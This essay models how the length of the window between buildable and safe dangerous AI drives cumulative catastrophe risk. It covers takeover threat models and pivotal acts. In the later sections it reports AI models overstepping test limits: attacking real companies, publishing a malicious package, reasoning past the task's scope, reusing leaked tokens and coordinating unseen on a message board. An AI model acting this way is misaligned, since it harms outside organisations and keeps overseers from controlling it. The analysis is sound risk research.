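# How long the window lasts between dangerous AI becoming buildable and becoming safe

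## What the window is and why its length matters

Many researchers expect companies to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work such as science, strategy and hacking. Such a system might pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend. If nobody could contain it, it could permanently take power away from humanity or kill everyone. "Dangerous AI" means a system capable enough to do this. The window opens when at least one actor, such as a company or a government, has the computing power, knowledge and money to build dangerous AI. It lasts until some event removes the danger or the catastrophe happens. Researchers disagree about whether the window will be short or long, and much of their disagreement about how risky AI is depends on the answer.

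Whether an AI system is harmful depends on its aims as well as its capability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Misalignment is failure at this. The paper's example is a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR classed it as a "misalignment incident". One agent's output described the exploit as outside the intended scope, then gave the task's impossibility and its peers' behaviour as reasons to continue.

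Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misalignment more narrowly, counting unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that picks the wrong stock while trying to make money for its owner has made a mistake but is not misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. As an employee becomes more competent, their presentations improve, but any theft becomes harder to catch.

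### The argument from many deployments

The window matters because developers have no method that guarantees alignment in a highly capable system, so each time somebody runs one, there is some chance of catastrophe. A careful actor can make that chance small but not zero. Profit, prestige, military advantage and the hope of curing diseases all give actors reasons to keep deploying, and enough small chances add up to a near-certainty. Carlsmith makes a milder version of the point by comparing deployment to carbon emissions, arguing that a single decision to deploy need not raise the risk by much, but small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors.

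He also considers a second kind of accumulation, in which many systems each do limited damage that adds up to a catastrophe no single system caused. This process does not fit the model of separate draws, but it also gets worse the longer it runs.

Suppose each draw carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that catastrophe has happened is a little under 10 percent after ten draws and above 99 percent after five hundred, even though the actors are equally careful in both cases. The conclusion that catastrophe is nearly certain therefore depends on an unstated premise about how many draws take place before something ends the run. A person who accepts every other step can still reject the conclusion if they expect the run to be short.

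The number of draws is also not quite the same as the length of the window in years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace an AI company, uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It splits the hazard in two, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. It builds up month by month, because a model in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard without changing step hazard.

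If nearly all the danger were step hazard on a single frontier, a ten-year window and a one-year window covering the same advance in capability would be about equally dangerous. The argument from many deployments holds only if there is substantial state hazard or if many actors each take the risky step themselves.

Some analyses simplify the matter to one draw. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that accumulates. The disease represents ordinary death and the other hazards of a world without superintelligence, while the surgery represents the danger from AI, which comes all at once. Bostrom grants in a footnote that deployment may be continuous and distributed, with no specific moment of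 launch, and he expects his structural points about timing to carry over. The assumption of one draw carries over less easily, since a distributed process could involve thousands.

### Deployment in Carlsmith's chain of steps

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the path from "somebody can build it" to catastrophe more fully than the short argument does. It has six premises about what happens by 2070, and he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

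| Step | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and models the world well enough to see what power would bring it | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| 3 | Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
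| (no number) | Somebody deploys a misaligned system | none given |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This scales to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6 | That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

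Carlsmith gives no separate estimate for deployment. Step 3 concerns how hard it is to build an aligned system, and step 4 starts from systems already in use. He devotes a chapter to deployment because people won't necessarily use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, people would not buy house-cleaning robots that killed cats.

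He answers that the worrying systems are those that perform well in testing. They look useful and well behaved, either because they are deceptive or because the tests did not cover the situations they later encounter, and the people in charge misjudge them or accept the risk for the reward. He adds that once some actors can build such systems, more and more will be able to, unless somebody actively tries to prevent it. These actors will differ in caution, and if there are enough of them, some will probably be reckless or overconfident. A system might also break out of a training environment without anybody deciding to deploy it.

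Carlsmith does not treat any of this as inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, but liability and regulation have kept them from abandoning safety. Early failures in weak systems, which he calls warning shots, could lead to product recalls, laws and treaties that make later draws safer. He doubts that warnings will be enough, and points to climate change, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that every draw carries the same risk.

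The number of draws affects his estimate only implicitly. Step 4 is the claim that *some* deployed systems do great damage, so his 65 percent covers all deployments up to 2070 combined. It doesn't show whether he expects a few very risky deployments or a great many fairly safe ones. He notes that later end dates would raise the numbers. An analysis based on a window asks when the draws begin and what stops them, instead of using 2070 as a fixed end date.

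### Four dates that people run together

Discussions of the window often speak of the time between "when we can build it" and "when we can make it safe". Each phrase covers two different dates:

- First build: one actor becomes able to build dangerous AI.
- Wide build: many actors become able to.
- Method: somebody has a way to make such AI reliably safe, at a cost that builders would accept.
- Adoption: everyone who builds dangerous AI uses the method.

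Safety is an extra requirement on top of function, which is a reason to expect that dangerous AI will become buildable before anyone knows how to make it safe. As Carlsmith observes, it is easier to cause a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the hydrogen bomb dates from the 1950s, while nobody has yet made a fusion reactor that supplies electricity. The fusion example is weak evidence at most, because a power station is a different machine from a bomb and not a safer version of it. The general argument also does not show how long the gap would be, and it could be only weeks.

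The table shows two invented histories. In both, first build happens in year 0 and wide build in year 2. In the "late method" history, the method arrives in year 5 and adoption follows in year 9. In the "early method" history, the method arrives a year before anybody can build dangerous AI, and adoption follows in year 3.

| Period measured | Late method | Early method |
|---|---|---|
| First build to method | 5 years | 0 |
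| First build to adoption | 9 years | 3 years |
| Wide build to method | 3 years | 0 |
| Wide build to adoption | 7 years | 1 year |

Two people who agree on every date in the late-method history could still disagree about the window's length, because it is three years measured to the method date and nine measured to adoption. When alignment comes first, the window measured to the method date is zero, but the window measured to adoption is zero only if every builder is already using the method when dangerous AI becomes possible to build. One reason adoption can lag is what Carlsmith mentions as the "alignment tax", the resources or capability that a builder gives up for safety, which puts careful actors at a disadvantage against careless ones.

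The starting date matters at least as much for the number of draws. An actor-year is one year in which one actor is able to run dangerous AI. If one actor can build it during the first two years of the late-method history and twenty can during the next seven, the first period contains two actor-years and the second contains 140.

Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short 2020 piece for the research group AI Impacts, describes the ordering that would produce the most draws, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks. The piece also sketches a variant in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world against unsafe AGI that others create soon afterwards. In that variant, the danger continues even though the method date precedes wide build.

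People easily mistake the front-runner's lead for the window. The lead is the time between the first actor building dangerous AI and the next actor being able to build it. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that is within a year of building transformative AI and has between six months and two years before a rival is likely to deploy anything comparable. He adds in a note that the whole situation may last longer, since Magma will be trying to stay ahead.

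Karnofsky also doubts that there is a single method date, because he expects a number of alignment problems, for systems of different capabilities, and no one point at which "the" problem is solved. Großmann goes further and argues that even for a precisely stated goal, there may be no general guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use, and that rare failures add up when systems run at large scale. Part of his argument relies on worst-case computational results, which he grants do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Still, if he is right, adoption lowers the hazard rate but not to zero.

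The threshold for "solved" therefore matters. McAleese suggests counting alignment as solved when the risk from the whole transition to superintelligence falls to about one in a thousand. Applying that figure to each draw would be a poor standard, because a thousand independent draws at that risk give a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

### What can end the run

Four kinds of event would close the window.

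- Builders solve alignment and all of them adopt the solution.
- Defences become good enough to contain dangerous AI, so that misaligned systems still appear but cannot do irreversible harm. Carlsmith expects that the world facing such systems would have much better means of detecting and constraining them than the world of 2021, partly thanks to other AI.
- One actor, or a coalition acting as one, becomes able to stop everybody else. Karnofsky discusses governments suppressing dangerous projects worldwide, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if need be.
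- Catastrophe happens.

A short window isn't necessarily safe, because catastrophe is on the list and could happen on the first draw. A pause in development isn't on the list because it changes the dates without ending the window. If the pause starts before first build, it delays the window. If it starts later, as Gan notes, it removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the models already in use continues.

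Even if alignment is solved, misuse might remain a danger. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which AI systems reliably do what their owners intend and the number of systems able to improve themselves keeps growing, until some owner tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. As with misalignment, the more chances there are for this to happen, the more likely it is to happen at least once.

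Some people expect a short window because they think takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) or a single dominant actor will decide the outcome soon after dangerous AI is first built. In McAleese's account, risk spikes when the first superintelligence appears and then probably stops growing, either because catastrophe has occurred or because an aligned superintelligence can prevent further risks. Others expect a long window because they think dangerous AI will keep getting cheaper to build and more actors will become able to build it, while alignment stays unsolved. Bergal, who presented such a scenario as a possibility to take seriously, not a forecast, judged an existential disaster much more likely if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can create AGI.

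## How the length of the window becomes a probability

If one draw ends in catastrophe with probability p, the world gets through it with probability 1 − p. If draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the world gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 5 percent risk per draw, the total risk passes one half on the fourteenth draw. If the risk per draw is p, it takes about 0.7/p draws to reach even odds, so making every draw ten times safer allows about ten times as many draws before that point. When draws carry different risks, their survival chances still multiply. Ten careful draws at 1 percent and one careless draw at 30 percent give a total risk of 37 percent, most of it from the careless draw.

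### Counting actor-years

Separate draws are an awkward fit for systems that run all day for months, and a hazard rate deals with this. Take a hazard of h per year and cut the year into k equal slices, each with risk h/k. The chance of getting through the year is (1 − h/k)^k. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−h), which means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power −h. Two actors running for one year double the exponent, and so does one actor running for two years. So

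risk = 1 − exp(−H), where H = hazard per actor-year × actor-years

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same form for the survival of civilisation as a whole. They define cumulative risk, H, as the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time.

Suppose one actor can run dangerous AI when the window opens, and the number grows linearly to six after two years, which matches a guess that five other actors will have followed by then. After t years there are 1 + 2.5t actors, so a window of T years contains T + 1.25T² actor-years. We assume a hazard of 5 percent per actor-year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

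| Length of window | Actor-years | H | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2 years | 7 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 4 years | 24 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 5 years | 36 | 1.8 | 84% |

Doubling the window from two years to four multiplies the actor-years by 3.4, because there are more actors in the added years. If the number of actors were fixed, doubling the window would only double the actor-years. This is the argument for calling length the key parameter. Starting from the five-year window, halving the hazard lowers the risk from 84 percent to 60 percent, while halving the length lowers it to 40 percent.

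The figures for longer windows depend on how the number of actors grows after year two. If it stopped at six, a five-year window would contain 25 actor-years and the risk would be 71 percent. If it kept multiplying by six every two years, the same window would contain 97 actor-years and the risk would be 99 percent.

Even if the risk is most sensitive to the length of the window, people may disagree more about the hazard. Somebody who puts the hazard at 0.05 percent per actor-year gets a risk under 2 percent for five years and about 7 percent for ten. That person can accept a long window fairly calmly. Agreeing on dates would not settle their dispute with somebody who puts the hazard at 5 percent.

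### A race between catastrophe and closure

The table treats the length of the window as known in advance. It's more realistic to say that catastrophe and the other closing events are racing each other. Let catastrophe arrive at a constant rate h, and let the other closing events (alignment adopted, defences that work, one actor able to stop the rest) arrive together at a constant rate c. Whichever comes first ends the run. The chance that catastrophe comes first is its share of the combined rate:

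risk = h/(h + c)

Leaving catastrophe aside, the mean time to closure is 1/c. If h is 10 percent a year, as it would be with two actors at 5 percent each, a mean closing time of two years gives c = 0.5 and a risk of 17 percent. If the mean is ten years, c = 0.1 and the risk is 50 percent.

Windows of exactly two and ten years would give 18 and 63 percent at the same hazard. Uncertainty about length therefore lowers the risk somewhat when the hazard is constant, because some windows close early and the risk from very long ones can't exceed 100 percent. Growth in the number of actors offsets this reduction. If the closing time in the worked example is random with a mean of two years, the risk is 29 percent, almost the same as for a window of exactly two years. Windows longer than four years make up only 14 percent of the cases but contribute about two fifths of the risk, so somebody who expects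 a short window but isn't sure of it should still take the chance of a long one seriously.

A constant c is a strong assumption, since it means that five years of failed alignment research do not bring success any closer. The two rates may also affect each other. An alarming but non-catastrophic failure could frighten governments into acting, which would raise c. A race between companies could draw researchers away from safety, which would both raise h and lower c.

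### When length matters less

If the first dangerous system either causes a catastrophe or gives its owner the means to stop everyone else, there is only one draw. If that draw carries a 20 percent risk, the total risk is 20 percent, however long the window would otherwise have lasted. A mixed case is also possible, in which a first draw at 30 percent comes before the run in the worked example. The risk for a six-month window then rises from 4 to 33 percent, nearly all of it from the first draw. The risk for a five-year window rises only from 84 to 89 percent.

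Length also matters less if the risk per draw falls quickly. If the hazard in the worked example starts at 5 percent per actor-year and halves every year, while the number of actors grows as before, a two-year window carries a risk of 15 percent and a five-year window 25 percent. Even a window that never closed would carry a risk of only 28 percent.

Long-run survival depends on how fast the hazard falls because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, it is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. A total hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, falls too slowly, because its sum over time still grows without limit. In the worked example, the number of actors grows roughly in proportion to t, so the hazard for each actor has to fall faster than 1/t² for there to be any chance of surviving an endless window. Steady growth in the number of actors can therefore outweigh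 steady but modest improvements in safety.

Bostrom considers when to make a single launch of superintelligence if the risk of launching falls over time. An early launch is best when safety progress is fast, because a short wait removes most of the danger, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are best when progress lies in between. He also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk from everything else. Suppose another year of work would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk from everything else is below 1.1 percent a year.

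Both calculations assume that somebody can choose the launch date for everyone. If six actors can launch and none can stop the others, the date depends on the least patient of them.

### State risk, step risk and the effect of speed

Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up over time, and step risk, which comes with a transition, explains much of the disagreement about the window's length. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

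The entry describes humanity making one transition, but there may be many transitions in a world with many builders. The table applies the 5 percent from the worked example in three ways.

| What carries the 5 percent | 2-year window | 4-year window |
|---|---|---|
| One step for the whole world | 5% | 5% |
| One step for each actor, on becoming able to build | 26% | 43% |
| Every actor-year (state risk) | 30% | 70% |

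When each actor faces its own step risk as it builds, the total step risk grows with the window only because new actors keep building. It stops growing once every actor that is going to build has done so. State risk continues for as long as anyone is running the systems.

Whether going faster is safer also depends on whether the danger is a state or a step. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom disliked rapid progress in computer hardware largely because he thought the state risks of waiting were small compared with the step risk from AI, so waiting would add little risk and leave more time to prepare. McAleese writes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to all other existential dangers combined, and to increase it if the danger from AI is relatively small.

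Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable view of speed. Their model covers technology in general, and in its simplest form the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to the cumulative risk its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there, so moving twice as fast halves each level's contribution. If a dangerous stretch has a hazard of 5 percent a year, crossing it in ten years carries a 39 percent risk, and crossing it in five carries a 22 percent risk. People living through the faster crossing might see danger rise sooner and conclude that speed was making things worse, although the total risk had fallen.

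This works only if safer levels lie ahead. If they don't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safer levels. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. Under standard assumptions, the hazard rises and later falls. In their example, the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

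In their analysis, the effect of speed on step risk, which they call transition risk, depends on how the hazard grows with speed. Suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, faster progress raises the danger per year but shortens the exposure by the same factor, so the total risk stays the same. This is how they read the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. If the power is 2, because hurried developers test less, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When all the danger comes from progress, stopping altogether is safest.

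A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier presentation of the growth model, expected the hazard to drop close to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. The model kept the hazard constant because it contained only state risk, while the reader was thinking of step risk. Which kind of risk applies to AI depends on whether an AI model that has run for a year without incident is still dangerous.

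The result favouring speed also depends on everything that affects the hazard speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of technological progress, so speeding up technology alone can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI could easily be like this. If alignment depends on slow human research and is adopted on a fixed date, faster progress in capability would open the window earlier without closing it earlier. In the worked example, opening a two-year window one year sooner raises the risk from 30 to 51 percent. If AI systems do most of the alignment research, the window also closes earlier, and the result might still hold.

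Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technology, since strict regulation is part of how growth makes the world safer in their model. They also assume that policy is optimal, but cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. A year later, in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. This is evidence against permanently halting all technology, but it is much less relevant to delaying one technology while work on its safety continues.

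### What counts as a draw

In the formula, p and n must use the same unit, which could be an actor, a training run, a public release or a single session of internal use. Any of these works if p is estimated for that unit. One developer operating for one year might count as one actor-year, a few releases or millions of sessions. A risk of 5 percent per actor-year, spread over a million sessions, is 0.000005 percent per session. Applying the 5 percent to each session instead would give a probability of catastrophe close to 100 percent within a day.

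The choice also affects what an observer notices, because somebody who counts only releases will miss anything that goes wrong earlier, as several things did in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

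In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

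Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that all four happened in tests it regularly runs before release. One of the models was an internal research model. The testers had switched off the safeguards used in the public versions to measure what the models could do. Sessions before release can therefore be riskier than sessions afterwards, even though far fewer people are using the system. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but a dangerous system could cause harm at the same stage.

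The incidents also show how the choice of unit affects how common a failure seems. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that reached real targets, or one in about 23,500. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, gives a rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and mentions that testing before a release involves at least thousands of runs. The failure was very rare per run, but counted per developer it happened several times in half a year. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so it would be wrong to treat the six as independent events.

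### Whether draws fail together

Suppose there are twenty draws and, as far as anybody can tell beforehand, each has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk depends on how the draws are related.

| Relation between draws | 20 draws | 40 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5 percent each | 64% | 87% |
| The risk is either 0 or 10 percent for every draw, with equal chances | 44% | 49% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 5% | 5% |

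In every row, twenty draws would produce one catastrophe on average if the world could continue after each one. Correlation concentrates these catastrophes in fewer worlds, and a world can be lost only once. The first draw is therefore as dangerous as before, but later draws add less to the probability of catastrophe. Doubling the number of draws adds 23 percentage points in the top row, 5 in the middle one and nothing in the bottom one.

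The middle row resembles the actual state of knowledge, because nobody is sure whether alignment is hard, and whatever makes it hard for one developer probably makes it hard for the others. In the worked example, an even chance that the hazard is 0 or 10 percent per actor-year brings the five-year risk down from 84 to 49 percent. Experience also becomes informative. After ten safe draws, the chance that the world is the dangerous kind falls from 50 percent to 26 percent, and the risk of the next draw falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, although nobody has become more careful. (This inference fails if misaligned systems behave well until they are strong enough to win, since a safe draw would then be poor evidence.)

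The 2026 incidents are a small example of correlated failure. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that a Meta model had broken into another company during a test, and that Irregular called it the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached a real website through an Irregular exercise whose fictional target had the same name as the site. In September Google confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model, dating from May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Irregular traced these to the same security issues.

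The four developers' failures are closer to a single failure, because their cause was a shared contractor and an internet connection that should have been shut. Counting by developer would overstate how many independent risks the world took.

The models behaved differently once they were outside. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, while Gemini stopped when it recognised that its targets were real. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points in the episode. So chance also affected what happened within each run, in addition to the shared fault.

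The companies also disagree about how much the models contributed. Irregular says the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic first blamed its incidents mostly on faulty operations, but concluded in September that its models had acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real. On Irregular's account, fixing the test environment removes most of the correlation. If Anthropic's later account is right, some of the risk lies in the models, and developers who train in similar ways may share that risk too.

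One failure can also make another more likely. In a separate test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach had earlier used an internal message board to help one another with tasks, without OpenAI's knowledge. Systems that can find what others have left behind, or cooperate, can't usefully be treated as independent draws. Their dependence could also make each draw more dangerous.

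Failures can make later draws safer when people hear about them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Anthropic began its review two days later, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, and had identified its first three incidents by the next day. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent, which is still high. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results carry over to real conditions.

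Later actors might instead be more reckless, because they are behind and have less to lose. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the choice between speed and safety and find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical factors. The hazard per actor may therefore change as more actors enter the field. If the first actor in the worked example has a hazard of 1 percent a year and each follower has 10 percent, the risk over a five-year window is 96 percent. If the first actor has 10 percent and each follower has 1 percent, because the followers have learned a great deal, the risk is 56 percent.

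Learning also has to happen in time. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, and in the meantime its own models and Google's broke into other companies through tests built by the same contractor.

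## The view that many actors follow soon after the first

The worked example assumed that five more actors catch up with the first within two years. That guess comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and one of the field's best-known pessimists. In a list of arguments published in 2022, he wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

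Yudkowsky gave a range in September 2021, in a long online debate about alignment with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful. He expected that once somebody could build AGI and scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, there would be at best a "3-month to 2-year period where only a very few actors have AGI". This best case assumed that people had already overcome many social obstacles, so that the few actors could decide not to scale their systems to the point of destroying the world. The period would end once too many actors had code that would destroy the world if somebody let it search further, on more chips.

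His range covers the time from first build to wide build, two of the four dates. He expects alignment to take much longer than that. The range starts after an earlier stage of roughly human-level AI, which he thought would last less than five years, though he was less sure of this than of some of his other claims. The 2022 list also has rivals destroying the world six months, one year or three years after the leader, so the two-year figure looks like a rough guess.

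Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 conversation not to present any one point as his main idea, because he chooses his points according to what the other person doubts. He also objected when Ngo summarised him as saying that alignment techniques "will" fall short. He wrote that he was describing where the current course leads, "not an inevitability".

### Why weaker actors catch up

Chips that can run AI are all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result. Actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power therefore become able to build dangerous AI. If the strongest actors all hold back, they only postpone the disaster, because weaker actors keep getting closer to being able to cause it. In Yudkowsky's view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the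 deadline.

A lab can't solve the problem by building something too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop another company that catches up six months later. He makes a similar point about research into what goes on inside AI models. If a careful lab discovers that its model is planning to kill people and refuses to run it, the lab still doesn't know how to build a safe one, and a less careful lab may run something similar two years later.

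In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was so grim for technical or social reasons. He answered that the reasons were technical. Even if a handful of projects coordinated well, he saw nothing they could do to prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He thought the same of a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. On this account, good coordination gives the leaders those few months or years, and they need an aligned AI to get any more time.

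### The pivotal act and the acute risk period

If alignment takes longer than the period when only a few actors can build dangerous AI, one of them has to use that period to stop everyone else from building it. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. The Arbital entry *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict so that people can't stretch it to cover any useful research. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread rapidly when MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

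Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that turns out badly, and most cards are neither. The deal continues until an ace appears or another card stops it. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. A card that slows the deal by 1 percent is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though it would still be valuable. Arbital also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an event that would not be pivotal.

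Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using self-replicating nanomachines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful the act has to be, and doesn't propose carrying it out. He has another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he considers it just as far outside what politicians would discuss.

He argues that if people could stop all other builders without superhuman AI, they could do it today. Stopping them therefore requires an AI that could kill everyone. Its builders have to align it well enough for one task, on the first attempt that matters, before too many others catch up.

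Ngo suggested acts that need less force. AI might monitor every potential AGI project, so that the US and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. It might produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make leaders slow progress, or do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept strict monitoring, and that looser monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. He thought AI could do the alignment research only if it could also write AI code and model human psychology in detail, abilities he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

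He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align. This seems too quick, because evidence can persuade people without manipulating them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face breach, for example, but Ngo's proposal requires much more than a pause in testing at one company. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and did not press the point, but he complained that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default".

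Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single pivotal act, for example by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk. *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) objects to institutions planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force, partly because of how such plans would affect relations between labs and militaries.

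MIRI calls the time before a pivotal act succeeds the "acute risk period". Rob Bensinger, who worked there, explained the term in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. During this period, somebody might destroy the world as soon as they work out how to build AGI. A pivotal act would begin a stable period, in which nobody can destroy the world with AGI and people have time to decide what kind of future they want.

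Bensinger thinks it would be enough at first to get an AI to carry out one limited task safely, such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. Full alignment, meaning an AI that acts on humanity's values as a whole, is much harder and could wait for the stable period. Even if people knew how to do the easier kind of alignment, he gave humanity only "double-digit odds", since somebody would still have to build the AI and carry out the act.

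Mitchell Porter, arguing with him, doubted that such a period would be stable. Anyone able to stop all other builders would become a kind of world government and would be greatly tempted to use its AI for other things. Controlling GPUs would also not work forever, because people can do the computing in other ways.

LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* uses the term more broadly, for any time when it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, including by nuclear war. In that sense the period may have begun decades before anybody could build dangerous AI, so it is not the same as the window.

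### When very many people can build

Yudkowsky's argument needs only a handful of actors. Bergal's scenario, in which unsafe AGI is within reach of very many people before anyone can build a safe one, involves far more. She thinks it is particularly likely if:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
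- Organisations can't keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to go as far as extorting researchers.

She was extrapolating from machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could protect their software from a determined and well-funded thief. These organisations also had a reason to stay open, since secrecy can make it harder to recruit talented people.

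One reader of Bergal's piece replied that the world will probably never reach the stage where many people can build AGI, because a couple of people will be able to first and one of them probably will. After that, things will quickly get much better or much worse. The reader allowed for two exceptions. Many people might become able to build AGI at about the same time, if there was plenty of spare hardware and the techniques were not secret. Or a ban on AGI research might work for a while, so the ability to build AGI could spread before anyone used it.

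Another reader thought that each actor able to build unaligned AGI might have only a 1 percent chance of doing so, in which case it would take about a hundred such actors before one did. The table shows how much this figure matters, assuming that every actor has the same chance of running dangerous AI at full strength and decides independently.

| Chance for each actor | At least one of 2 runs it | At least one of 6 | At least one of 100 |
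|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 63% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | over 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | over 99% |

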